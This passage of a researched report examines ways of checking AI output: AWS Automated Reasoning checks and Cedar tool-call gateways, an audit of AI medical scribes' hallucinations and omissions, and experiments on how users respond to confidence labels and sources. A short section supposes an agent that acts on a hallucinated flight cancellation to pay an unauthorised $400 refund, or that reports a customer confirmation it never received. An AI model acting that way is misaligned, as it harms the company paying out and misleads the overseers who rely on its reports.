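| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
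| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Judge model, three runs must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| Judge model with extended reasoning, one run | 55.0% | 8.8% | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Approve nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.0% |

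The ordinary accuracy of the configuration behind the 99% claim is therefore 42.4%, lower than if it had approved every answer. AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. That month, *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS post for startups, went further and claimed that over 99% of the answers marked Valid in the benchmark were correct. In the published results, 169 of 179 were correct (94.4%), so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

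An and colleagues defend soundness because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will receive a wrong approval. They also acknowledge that the measure is incomplete without the share of correct answers approved. Both points are fair, but the advertisements omit that share.

Most of the benefit seems to come from requiring agreement between translations. With one translation, the check approved 27 wrong answers and 317 correct ones. A single run of the judge model without extended reasoning approved 35 wrong answers and 400 correct ones, which is almost the same ratio. Requiring three translations to agree cut the wrong approvals to 10, while requiring three runs of the judge to agree cut them only to 30. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and a current model might do better.

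At these rates, the check would approve about 14,600 good answers and 36 bad ones in the bank's month of 100,000 answers. About 99.8% of the approved answers would be right, compared with 98% of all answers. The check would leave about 85,300 answers unapproved, and 2.3% of those would be bad. Reviewing the unapproved answers at three minutes each would take employees nearly 4,300 hours.

Several person-hours spent reviewing and correcting the rules for the airline's refund policy raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. However, the test contained only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while making their corrections.

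Revising answers can help more of them pass the check. On policies from six businesses, the share rated Valid rose from 9% to 46% after a language model revised its answers over three rounds using the solver's feedback. However, the same check also graded the revisions. In a separate experiment on the benchmark questions, the check approved 23.6% of answers after up to ten rounds, and the reported figures imply that a panel of three judge-model runs rejected about 43% of those. The judges also make mistakes, but a disagreement this large makes it hard to trust the 46% as a measure of correct answers.

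No independent test of the service seems to exist. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), for example, repeats AWS's benchmark figure of over 99% without retesting it. The altered questions are not public, so outsiders can't reproduce the result exactly. An and colleagues concede that their artificial errors may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

### Suitable questions

The method suits questions whose answers depend on a limited number of explicit conditions, such as who qualifies for a benefit, what a service costs, or how much a customer may borrow. The paper's example is a park with a $50 entry fee, a low-season price, a senior discount, prepaid credits and a tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Two Claude models from 2025 gave the same answer, because the usual senior price is $35.75. Solvers are good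 at searching combinations of such options, and the solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total to $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount.

Automated Reasoning checks don't suit open factual questions. A company can't write rules that settle every question about history, medicine or the news, and a claim that matches no variable goes unchecked. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the checks might rate Valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The solver also assumes the premises are true, so it doesn't verify that an employee has worked at the company for 18 months.

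Long documents are a problem because people have to review the rules the model extracts. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. Reading them at one a minute would take more than 24 hours, and a reviewer would still have to work out how they interact. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are also difficult to translate into rules.

The check supports only US English and cannot test a streamed answer until it is complete. It takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, far longer than HaluGate or a Grounding Probe. But the price is low. Buliani and colleagues estimate $13.60 for 100,000 short answers, excluding the cost of rewriting.

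### Stopping an agent's action

A false statement can mislead a customer, as in the Air Canada refund dispute. An AI agent that acts on a hallucinated fact can also pay out money before anyone reads its output. For example, an airline's agent might wrongly conclude that a flight was cancelled and call the refund tool to pay out $400.

AWS sells a separate product for this, called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Buliani and colleagues explain that it checks every tool call at a gateway outside the agent, before the tool runs. The company deploying the agent writes rules in Cedar, a permissions language, that specify who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. If the company caps automatic refunds at $200, the gateway blocks the $400 refund regardless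 of the agent's confidence.

A tool call already has a structured form, with an action, an amount and a customer number, so the gateway doesn't need a language model to interpret it. This removes the translation errors that affect written answers. But the cap would still allow a $150 refund for the same imaginary cancellation. To stop that, a rule has to check the flight's status in the airline's booking system, because if the agent supplies the status, the hallucinated cancellation satisfies the rule. Similarly, a rule for changes to a customer's record should look for the customer's confirmation, not the agent's report of one.

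Agents can also submit their own conclusions to Automated Reasoning checks before acting. This can catch faulty reasoning about a policy earlier, but it brings back the translation step, and it protects the company only if the agent runs the check.

Writing correct rules remains difficult. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that enforces formal rules on agents' tool calls. Its developers spent a few hours turning each benchmark's policy into rules, and later had to correct some and add missing ones. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested how well Claude could turn 372 written access policies into Rego, another rule language. A single prompt produced code that compiled for 20.7% of the policies, and a longer process with several checks raised this to 54.0%. Code that compiles can still express the wrong rule. AWS's software checks for Cedar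 rules that permit everything or nothing, but it cannot detect that a $2,000 limit should have been $200.

AWS announced a preview of Greenlight on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, describes it as keeping agents within limits a company defines. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief security officer said it uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls.

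### The record that a check leaves

For each check, AWS recommends that the application save the time, the question and answer, the premises and claims, the result, the rules that support it and the policy version. The application should also record every rewrite and what it did with the answer. With this record and the rules, an outside examiner can repeat the proof using a theorem prover, which isn't possible with a probe's score or a judge model's explanation. Being able to repeat the proof is useful where the law requires a company to keep logs.

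The proof covers only the step from the premises to the claim. In AWS's sample log entry, an employee asks, "Am I eligible for parental leave?" and the assistant says yes. The entry lists full-time = true and months = 24 as premises, although neither the question nor the answer mentions them. An auditor could confirm that a full-time employee with two years' service is eligible, but would need the personnel file or an earlier message to check that this employee meets those conditions.

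## AI medical scribes: a vendor's safeguards and an outside audit

Rules like those a company can write from its leave policy cannot determine what a patient told a doctor. An AI medical scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note that the doctor would otherwise type. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's medical record.

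Other doctors, nurses and pharmacists rely on an AI scribe's notes, usually without access to the conversation. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest pain consultation in which the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early for suspected heart attacks, so anyone who trusted this note might withhold it. In another consultation, the doctor recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the same product recorded half that dose.

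### Abridge's safeguards

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from the American scribe company Abridge, describes how the company tries to prevent such errors. Abridge's models first write a draft from the transcript and relevant parts of the patient's electronic record. A detector then rates how well the conversation supports each factual claim, using five levels. The diabetes and chest pain examples in the table are Abridge's, and the rest are illustrations.

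| Level of support | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The transcript contains the same information | The patient reports a week of coughing, and the note gives "cough for one week" |
| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would confidently infer it | The doctor continues metformin and monitors HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and the note mentions diabetes |
| Questionable inference | It is plausible, but so are other readings | The patient has run out of tablets, and the note describes her as often missing doses |
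| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript suggests it | The note describes clear lungs, which nobody discussed |
| Contradiction | The transcript conflicts with it | The patient mentions chest pain, and the note has "denies chest pain" |

Abridge's guidelines also grade the severity of claims that lack direct support. A major error is likely to harm the patient's care or has a real chance of causing substantial harm. A moderate error could plausibly affect care but is unlikely to cause substantial harm, and a minimal error has little or no effect. The guidelines treat subtle mistakes, such as a slightly wrong dose, as especially serious because a reader can easily miss them.

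Abridge trained the detector on more than 50,000 examples from public data on hallucinations and from clinical transcripts, records and notes. The detector also writes out its reasoning for each claim. A second automated system reads both, then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm.

In Abridge's example, a doctor asks a patient with depression about medication. The patient says he thinks he has been taking Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself and says Lexapro. The first draft of the note lists Prozac. The detector flags this because the patient later changed his answer, and the second system replaces Prozac with Lexapro. A check that only searched the transcript for the drug's name would have missed the error, since the patient did say "Prozac". A doctor skimming the note might miss it too, because both drugs are common antidepressants.

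The clinician who saw the patient reviews the corrected draft before it enters the record. A feature called Linked Evidence shows the evidence behind each AI-written summary, so the clinician can check a doubtful statement without searching the whole conversation.

Abridge reports that its system caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark with over 10,000 realistic encounters, while GPT-4o caught 82%. Abridge made the unsupported claims by altering realistic ones. The white paper gives no false positive rate, so the 97% is hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every claim would catch 100% of the unsupported ones.

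Suppose 1,000 draft notes contain 30,000 claims, of which 450 (1.5%) are unsupported. At 97% recall, the detector catches about 437 of them. If it also flags 1% of the supported claims, it raises 296 false alarms, and about 60% of its flags are right. If it flags 10%, it raises 2,955 false alarms, and only 13% are right.

As in Microsoft's service, a false alarm can lead to a needless change to a true statement. Abridge's second system can dismiss false alarms, but the company doesn't report how often it does so, or how often it wrongly dismisses correct flags. The 97% therefore measures detection only, and the white paper gives no error rate for the corrected drafts or for the notes that clinicians sign.

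### An audit of three products

Fox and colleagues published their audit in August 2026. It covers three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, so readers can't tell whether Abridge's is among them. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and could gain business if hospitals decide that scribes need outside testing. But the audit used none of Composo's commercial products, and the team released its findings, prompts and code so that others can repeat the method.

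The researchers ran 142 consultations through the products. Of these, 57 were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios that the researchers had written. Scribe A wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. The team then looked for errors in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
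2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate and discarded the least important, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately compared each remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could reasonably defend what the scribe had written. GPT-5.4 settled the 812 cases in which they disagreed.

This left 618 verified findings across 177 notes (31.3%, with a 95% interval from 27.0% to 35.6%). Many findings describe the same mistake in different words, and about 265 distinct errors remained after a model grouped the duplicates.

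About 63% of the findings were hallucinations, meaning additions or wrong statements, and 23% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or fit no category. The table shows the five largest groups and one small group relevant to Abridge's example.

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (approx.) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
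| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
| Invented date | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Invented examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | A note of a telephone consultation included findings from a physical examination |
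| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | A doctor proposed a thumb splint and at once chose a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint |

The splint and Prozac errors have the same cause. In both cases, a speaker revised what they had said, but the scribe kept the first version. Two of the three products made the splint error, though the evidence comes from a single consultation.

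Fox and colleagues also graded severity. They rated 476 of 617 findings, about three quarters, as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change treatment or endanger the patient. That proportion doesn't apply to all scribe errors, because the earlier steps had already removed most of the less important ones.

The products received no patient records, which probably inflated the error count. A scribe connected to a hospital's records would normally have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%. The products still filled gaps with made-up details, and they might do the same in a hospital when the recording is unclear and the patient's records don't supply the answer.

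The audit also used no real consultations, which are longer and messier than staged ones and cover more specialties. The overall error rate depends heavily on the material used. Verified errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings, against 18.3% and 13.5% for the two sets of scenarios that the researchers wrote. The overall rate of 31.3% is therefore a poor prediction for any particular clinic.

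The rates for the individual products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but the products can't be ranked fairly on these figures. Scribe A received finished transcripts, so it could not make transcription errors, while B and C worked from replayed audio.

The audit also doesn't show whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors, because it has no doctors' notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study (Palm and colleagues, 2025) that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. They also cite a blinded comparison (Reddy and colleagues, 2026) in which thirty raters scored notes from eleven AI products below human notes on every aspect of quality.

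### What the clinicians' checks show

Two clinicians checked samples of the audit's results without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. A co-author who is a physician reviewed 21 verified findings and upheld 20. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study reviewed 12 different ones and upheld them all. Because the samples were so small, the true share of correct findings could be as low as about 76%.

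The samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. In total, they judged 45 of the 46 items they reviewed to be real errors. Either nearly everything they saw was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error and asks whether it is genuine. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. If the clinicians were right about the 13, the models rejected many real errors, and the 31.3% figure is too low.

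### How the reviewer's instructions change the result

To measure how much the count depends on the reviewer, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They changed only the instruction and its closing question, keeping the same model, transcripts and settings.

The strict instruction was for the model to reject a candidate if the scribe's wording was at all defensible, if the error was clinically unimportant, or if there was any doubt. The lenient one was to accept anything a reasonable colleague would want fixed before sign-off, including minor or debatable points.

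| Reviewer | Candidates accepted | Share of candidates | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with tiebreak, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction multiplied the number of accepted errors by more than eight. GPT-5.5 alone found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. A report based on GPT-5.5 alone could have said that one note in two contained errors.

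The two instructions define an error differently, so neither 9.3% nor 79.0% is the true share. A hospital needs a definition near the strict end to estimate how often a scribe endangers patients, and the lenient one to estimate how much editing its doctors will have to do. The strict instruction also has a drawback for safety, because it counts every doubtful case in the scribe's favour.

The definition also affects how products compare. Under the strict review, the worst product's share of accepted candidates was about four and a half times the best product's. Under the lenient review, the ratio was only 1.2, and products B and C swapped ranks. A vendor that chooses its own definition can therefore change its rank as well as its error rate.

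Other studies have also found that measured error rates vary with the definition of an error or the method of review. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study by Vachhani and colleagues (2026), in which the share flagged as hallucinated fell from 35.2% to 9.1% on the same notes when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. Abridge makes the same distinction between its second and third levels of support, and clinicians can disagree about which level a claim belongs in. In another vendor's study, by Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%.

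### Errors per sentence and errors per note

An error rate also depends on its unit, as with OpenAI's separate figures for claims and whole responses. *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, reports that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes contained hallucinations. The study first appeared in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025. All its authors worked at Tortus AI, a British scribe company. They had GPT-4 write notes on 25 mock consultations in 18 configurations, most of which varied the prompt. At least two doctors annotated each note, and senior clinicians reviewed the annotations.

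If errors were independent, the share of 20-sentence notes with at least one hallucination would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 = 0.26, or 26%.

The study's notes were longer, with about 29 sentences each, which raises the figure to 35%. The real share of notes with a hallucination was probably lower, because errors cluster. One configuration produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while the configuration it was meant to improve on produced nine. The 191 hallucinated sentences can't have affected more than 191 of the 450 notes, or 42%.

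The clustering also means the 1.47% figure doesn't describe any single product, because it averages results from prompts that worked well and from designs the researchers rejected. The similarity between 35% and the audit's 31.3% is largely a coincidence, since the studies used different models, definitions and reviewers.

Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one example, GPT-4 added an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned. In another, it wrote that the patient had no other significant symptoms, although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot.

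They then scored the risk of each kind of error from 1 to 5 by combining its likelihood with its worst consequence, a method borrowed from medical device safety. An error that could kill one patient scores 2 if it occurs in about 1% of notes and 4 if it occurs in about 60%. The scale is coarse. A potentially fatal error in one note out of ten scores 3, the same as a minor inconvenience in nine notes out of ten. A hospital using such a table should review severe errors separately, since they can score the same as common but minor ones.

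### Omissions

The same study found far more omissions than hallucinations. The notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, or nearly four per note. Asgari and colleagues report this as 3.45% of transcript sentences, compared with 1.47% of note sentences for hallucinations. These percentages understate the difference in counts because the transcripts contained nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

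They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major, against 17% of omissions. This is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with about 84 hallucinations. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

Omissions made up 23% of errors in the audit by Fox and colleagues, compared with 54% to 86% in the three earlier audits they use for comparison. Their strict review explains much of the difference, because it accepted 24.6% of candidate errors involving invented facts but only 6.1% of those involving omissions. Reviewers can check an invented dose against the transcript, but to call something an omission they must judge what the note should contain, and that judgment is easier to dispute.

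Abridge's detector, as the company describes it, checks only the claims in the draft, so it can't find omissions. Judge models that read the whole transcript and note could in principle detect omissions, but they do so poorly. The audit's companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested this on notes with known errors.

The researchers listed the facts in each transcript and prepared a note containing the main ones. They then removed one fact from 293 notes, added or altered one in 202, and kept 112 unchanged for comparison. Eight versions of a judge model scored the notes, and the researchers measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the unchanged version, counting ties as half. As with AUROC, random scoring would give 0.5 on this measure.

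The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Asking explicitly about missing information, running the judge eight times and rewriting the prompt all helped only a little. The companion paper's explanation is that the model can compare an invented fact with the transcript but has no text to look up when a fact is missing.

Two methods worked better. To find gaps in a note, both have a model list the facts that the conversation established, then look for each one in the note. One method does this in separate steps and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The other uses a single prompt, written by an optimisation program, and gives the model plenty of room to reason. Fox and colleagues also tried both methods, and the best of the eight judges, on real notes from the audit.

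| Method | Omissions caught, test notes | Complete notes flagged | Omissions caught, scribes' notes | Notes without verified errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The thresholds from the test notes didn't suit the scribes' notes. Each test note lacked one fact by design, but real notes leave out many, so both methods raised far more flags on the scribes' notes. Some of those flags were probably right, because the audit's strict review had rejected many possible omissions.

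With a stricter threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions in the scribes' notes and flagged 5.2% of the notes without verified errors. In the audit, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. If a clinic's notes were similar, roughly half of the flags at this setting would be correct, but the prompt would still miss about two thirds of the omissions. The share of correct flags would be far higher than for the hallucination detectors on the bank's answers, and much of that advantage comes from omissions being so common.

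The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note but returns only a score, so the doctor has to find the missing fact. The separate steps cost 45 cents per note and identify the missing fact. They flagged 45 notes with omissions, and in 34 of those they identified an omission that the audit had verified.

Neither method reliably detects a fact that is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, an allergy might be missing from the allergy list but mentioned in the discussion of treatment. Of 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. This kind of error loses less information than leaving the fact out entirely, but a pharmacist who reads only the allergy list would still miss the allergy.

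Planted errors can also make a detector look better than it is. The best ordinary judge scored 0.94 at detecting added or altered facts in the notes that Fox and colleagues had prepared, but 0.83 in medical texts with errors that physicians had labelled. The physician-labelled texts came without transcripts, so the tasks differed, but the gap is still a reason to expect less than 97% from Abridge's detector on errors that the company's own models make.

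### What clinicians catch when they sign

Abridge says that no automated check is perfect, but that its checks and clinician review together ensure the accuracy of the notes that enter the record. According to Fox and colleagues, Britain's medicines regulator does not treat a scribe that summarises consultations as a medical device, as long as a clinician reviews the summaries. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, requires hospitals to obtain a scribe's error and omission rates from its supplier and to audit their notes, but it sets no standard method for measuring those rates.

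Neither Abridge nor the audit measured how many errors clinicians catch at sign-off. The companion paper by Fox and colleagues collects the nearest evidence, which comes from other tasks. When physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed omissions about as often as other errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of words missing from reports, but a missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because it often leaves a broken sentence.

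If clinicians caught the errors in a third of the audit's flawed notes, about 21% of all notes would enter the record with a verified error, and if they caught half, about 16% would. These are rough estimates. A doctor signing a note was in the room, which helps in spotting errors, but may have seen fifteen other patients since.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can also mislead experts who would have reached the right answer alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

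| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect may not be the same size for medical scribes, because reading a mammogram is different from checking a note against one's memory of a conversation. The order of events is still relevant, because a doctor who has signed dozens of accurate notes has also learned to trust the scribe. Participants at a workshop run by Britain's medicines regulator also raised the concern that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

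Evidence links should make it quicker to check a suspicious statement, but the doctor has to suspect it first, and an invented date or a plausible drug name gives little reason to. Links that start from statements in the note also can't lead the doctor to something the note leaves out.

Fox and colleagues suggest that doctors concentrate on the parts of a note where serious errors were most common. They should compare the allergies, medicines and doses with what the patient said, and check that any examination in the note took place. They should also check that the note includes the diagnosis they gave the patient and doesn't list planned tests or prescriptions as done. If the scribe has no access to the patient's record, they should check the name and sex too. This would take less time than rereading the transcript, but the audit did not test how many more errors doctors would catch.

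## What users do with confidence labels, sources and warnings

A doctor has to check an AI-written note before signing it, but a bank customer has no duty to check a chatbot's answer about fees. When a detector flags such an answer, the company can show the customer a warning, a confidence score or a link to the source. These help only if customers stop acting on wrong answers and keep acting on right ones.

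### Trust, skepticism, verification and reliance

Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer that closing a new account and moving the money costs $25 in total, when it costs $45. Her trust is how reliable she expects the assistant to be. The research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three further concepts. Skepticism is recognising that this answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which can fail if, for example, she finds the $25 closing fee in the fee schedule but overlooks the $20 transfer fee. Reliance is whether the answer affects what she does.

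A user may act on an answer she doubts because she is in a hurry, or reject a correct answer without checking anything. Acting on a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) takes the idea of calibrated trust from Lee and See's older model of trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust falls short of it.

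Even users who have an accurate view of the system's average reliability need to know which answers are doubtful. If 98% of the assistant's answers are good, a customer who believes exactly that may reasonably act on every answer, including the bad ones.

Most research concentrates on reliance. All 18 studies listed by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning fails to change behaviour, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

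### How people read "85% confident"

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combines interviews, a survey and an experiment, all from 2025. When they did the research, four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

They first interviewed eight regular AI users in the United States, aged 16 to 29. The participants looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects, with ratings such as "high confidence" or "85%". All eight thought it useful to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood confidence in different ways. The table applies four of these interpretations to the bank.

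| Reading of "85% confident" | What the bank's customer would conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Answers like this are wrong about one time in seven |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | If the answer makes seven statements, about one is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The rest may be true but is not in the fee schedule |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is nothing left to check |

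Several people switched between readings during one interview. Most still preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. The last reading is the most dangerous because users then treat a confidence score as a reason not to verify the answer. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

The detectors in earlier sections don't produce any of these four quantities exactly. HaluGate, for example, estimates whether the source supports each word, not whether the answer is right. A company could avoid the ambiguity by displaying something it has measured, such as "one in five answers with this warning turned out to be wrong". That would also avoid exaggerating the risk of error. The low-confidence mock-up showed 30%, but about 80% of the bank's flagged answers are right.

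The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81% had received a false or inaccurate answer, although 27% said this happened only rarely. Only 39 people said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common checks were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources, while asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Even so, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play, entertainment or games.

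### The experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each for at least 30 seconds. In the screenshot, a chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as a labetalol starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

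The researchers also varied the display. A control group saw only the answer. The other groups saw one of five indicators:

- a label under the answer with "high" or "low" confidence
- the same rating in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group.

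| Comparison | Accuracy rating, before the truth | Trust, before | Trust, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers against wrong ones | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Confidence labels or source icons against percentages | No significant difference | 0.13 to 0.16 | No significant difference |
| Gardening answers against medical ones | 0.16, among people shown a confidence rating | 0.25 | Medical answers still lower |

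Before learning the truth, participants could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63 (d = 0.16). If ratings follow bell curves, a random person who saw a right answer would give a higher rating than a random person who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time. This figure is equivalent to AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. For trust ratings after participants learned the truth, the corresponding figure is 91%.

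Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but none of the five indicators differed significantly from showing no indicator. Once people knew the truth, the differences between indicators disappeared. That last result is weak evidence about whether indicators are useful, because someone who already knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an indicator.

The level of confidence mattered somewhat more than the format. Answers labelled high-confidence scored 3.77 for perceived accuracy and those labelled low-confidence 3.62, about the same gap as between right and wrong answers. The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A low-confidence label therefore lowers belief in any answer it accompanies, so it helps only to the extent that the detector puts it on wrong answers.

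Among people who saw a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer proved right and fell by 1.42 when it proved wrong. Wrong answers with high ratings caused the largest falls, so Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards low ratings. But people also trusted answers with high ratings more at first, so part of the larger fall may come from that higher starting point.

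People trusted medical answers less than the others, both before and after they learned the truth. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence ratings had less influence on medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence in their analysis of accuracy judgments. The medical answers also ended with advice to consult a professional, which may have lowered their ratings regardless of the confidence indicator.

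The experiment measured perceptions rather than consequential decisions, such as choosing a dose. Participants could not open a source or ask another question. A trust rating of 3 out of 5 does not show whether someone would follow a chatbot's advice.

### Displays that separate right answers from wrong ones

Two other experiments measured whether people adopted an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

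Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people for two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The control group saw ordinary advice. The second group also saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information, and the third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw advice that implied its answer without stating it.

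The table shows how often people adopted right and wrong answers. The figures from Bo and colleagues are for the LSAT questions and include only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Experiment | Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
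| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Bo and colleagues | Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| | Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| | Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone made people follow wrong answers less often and right answers slightly more often. The increase for right answers could be chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers almost certainly isn't (p = 0.002). Most of the benefit disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources. People then followed 76.9% of wrong answers, close to the 78.2% they followed with neither. Ordinary chatbots usually explain their answers, so sources will probably help their users less.

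Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the sources on offer. More careful people may be more likely to click, so opening a source may not account for the whole difference. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

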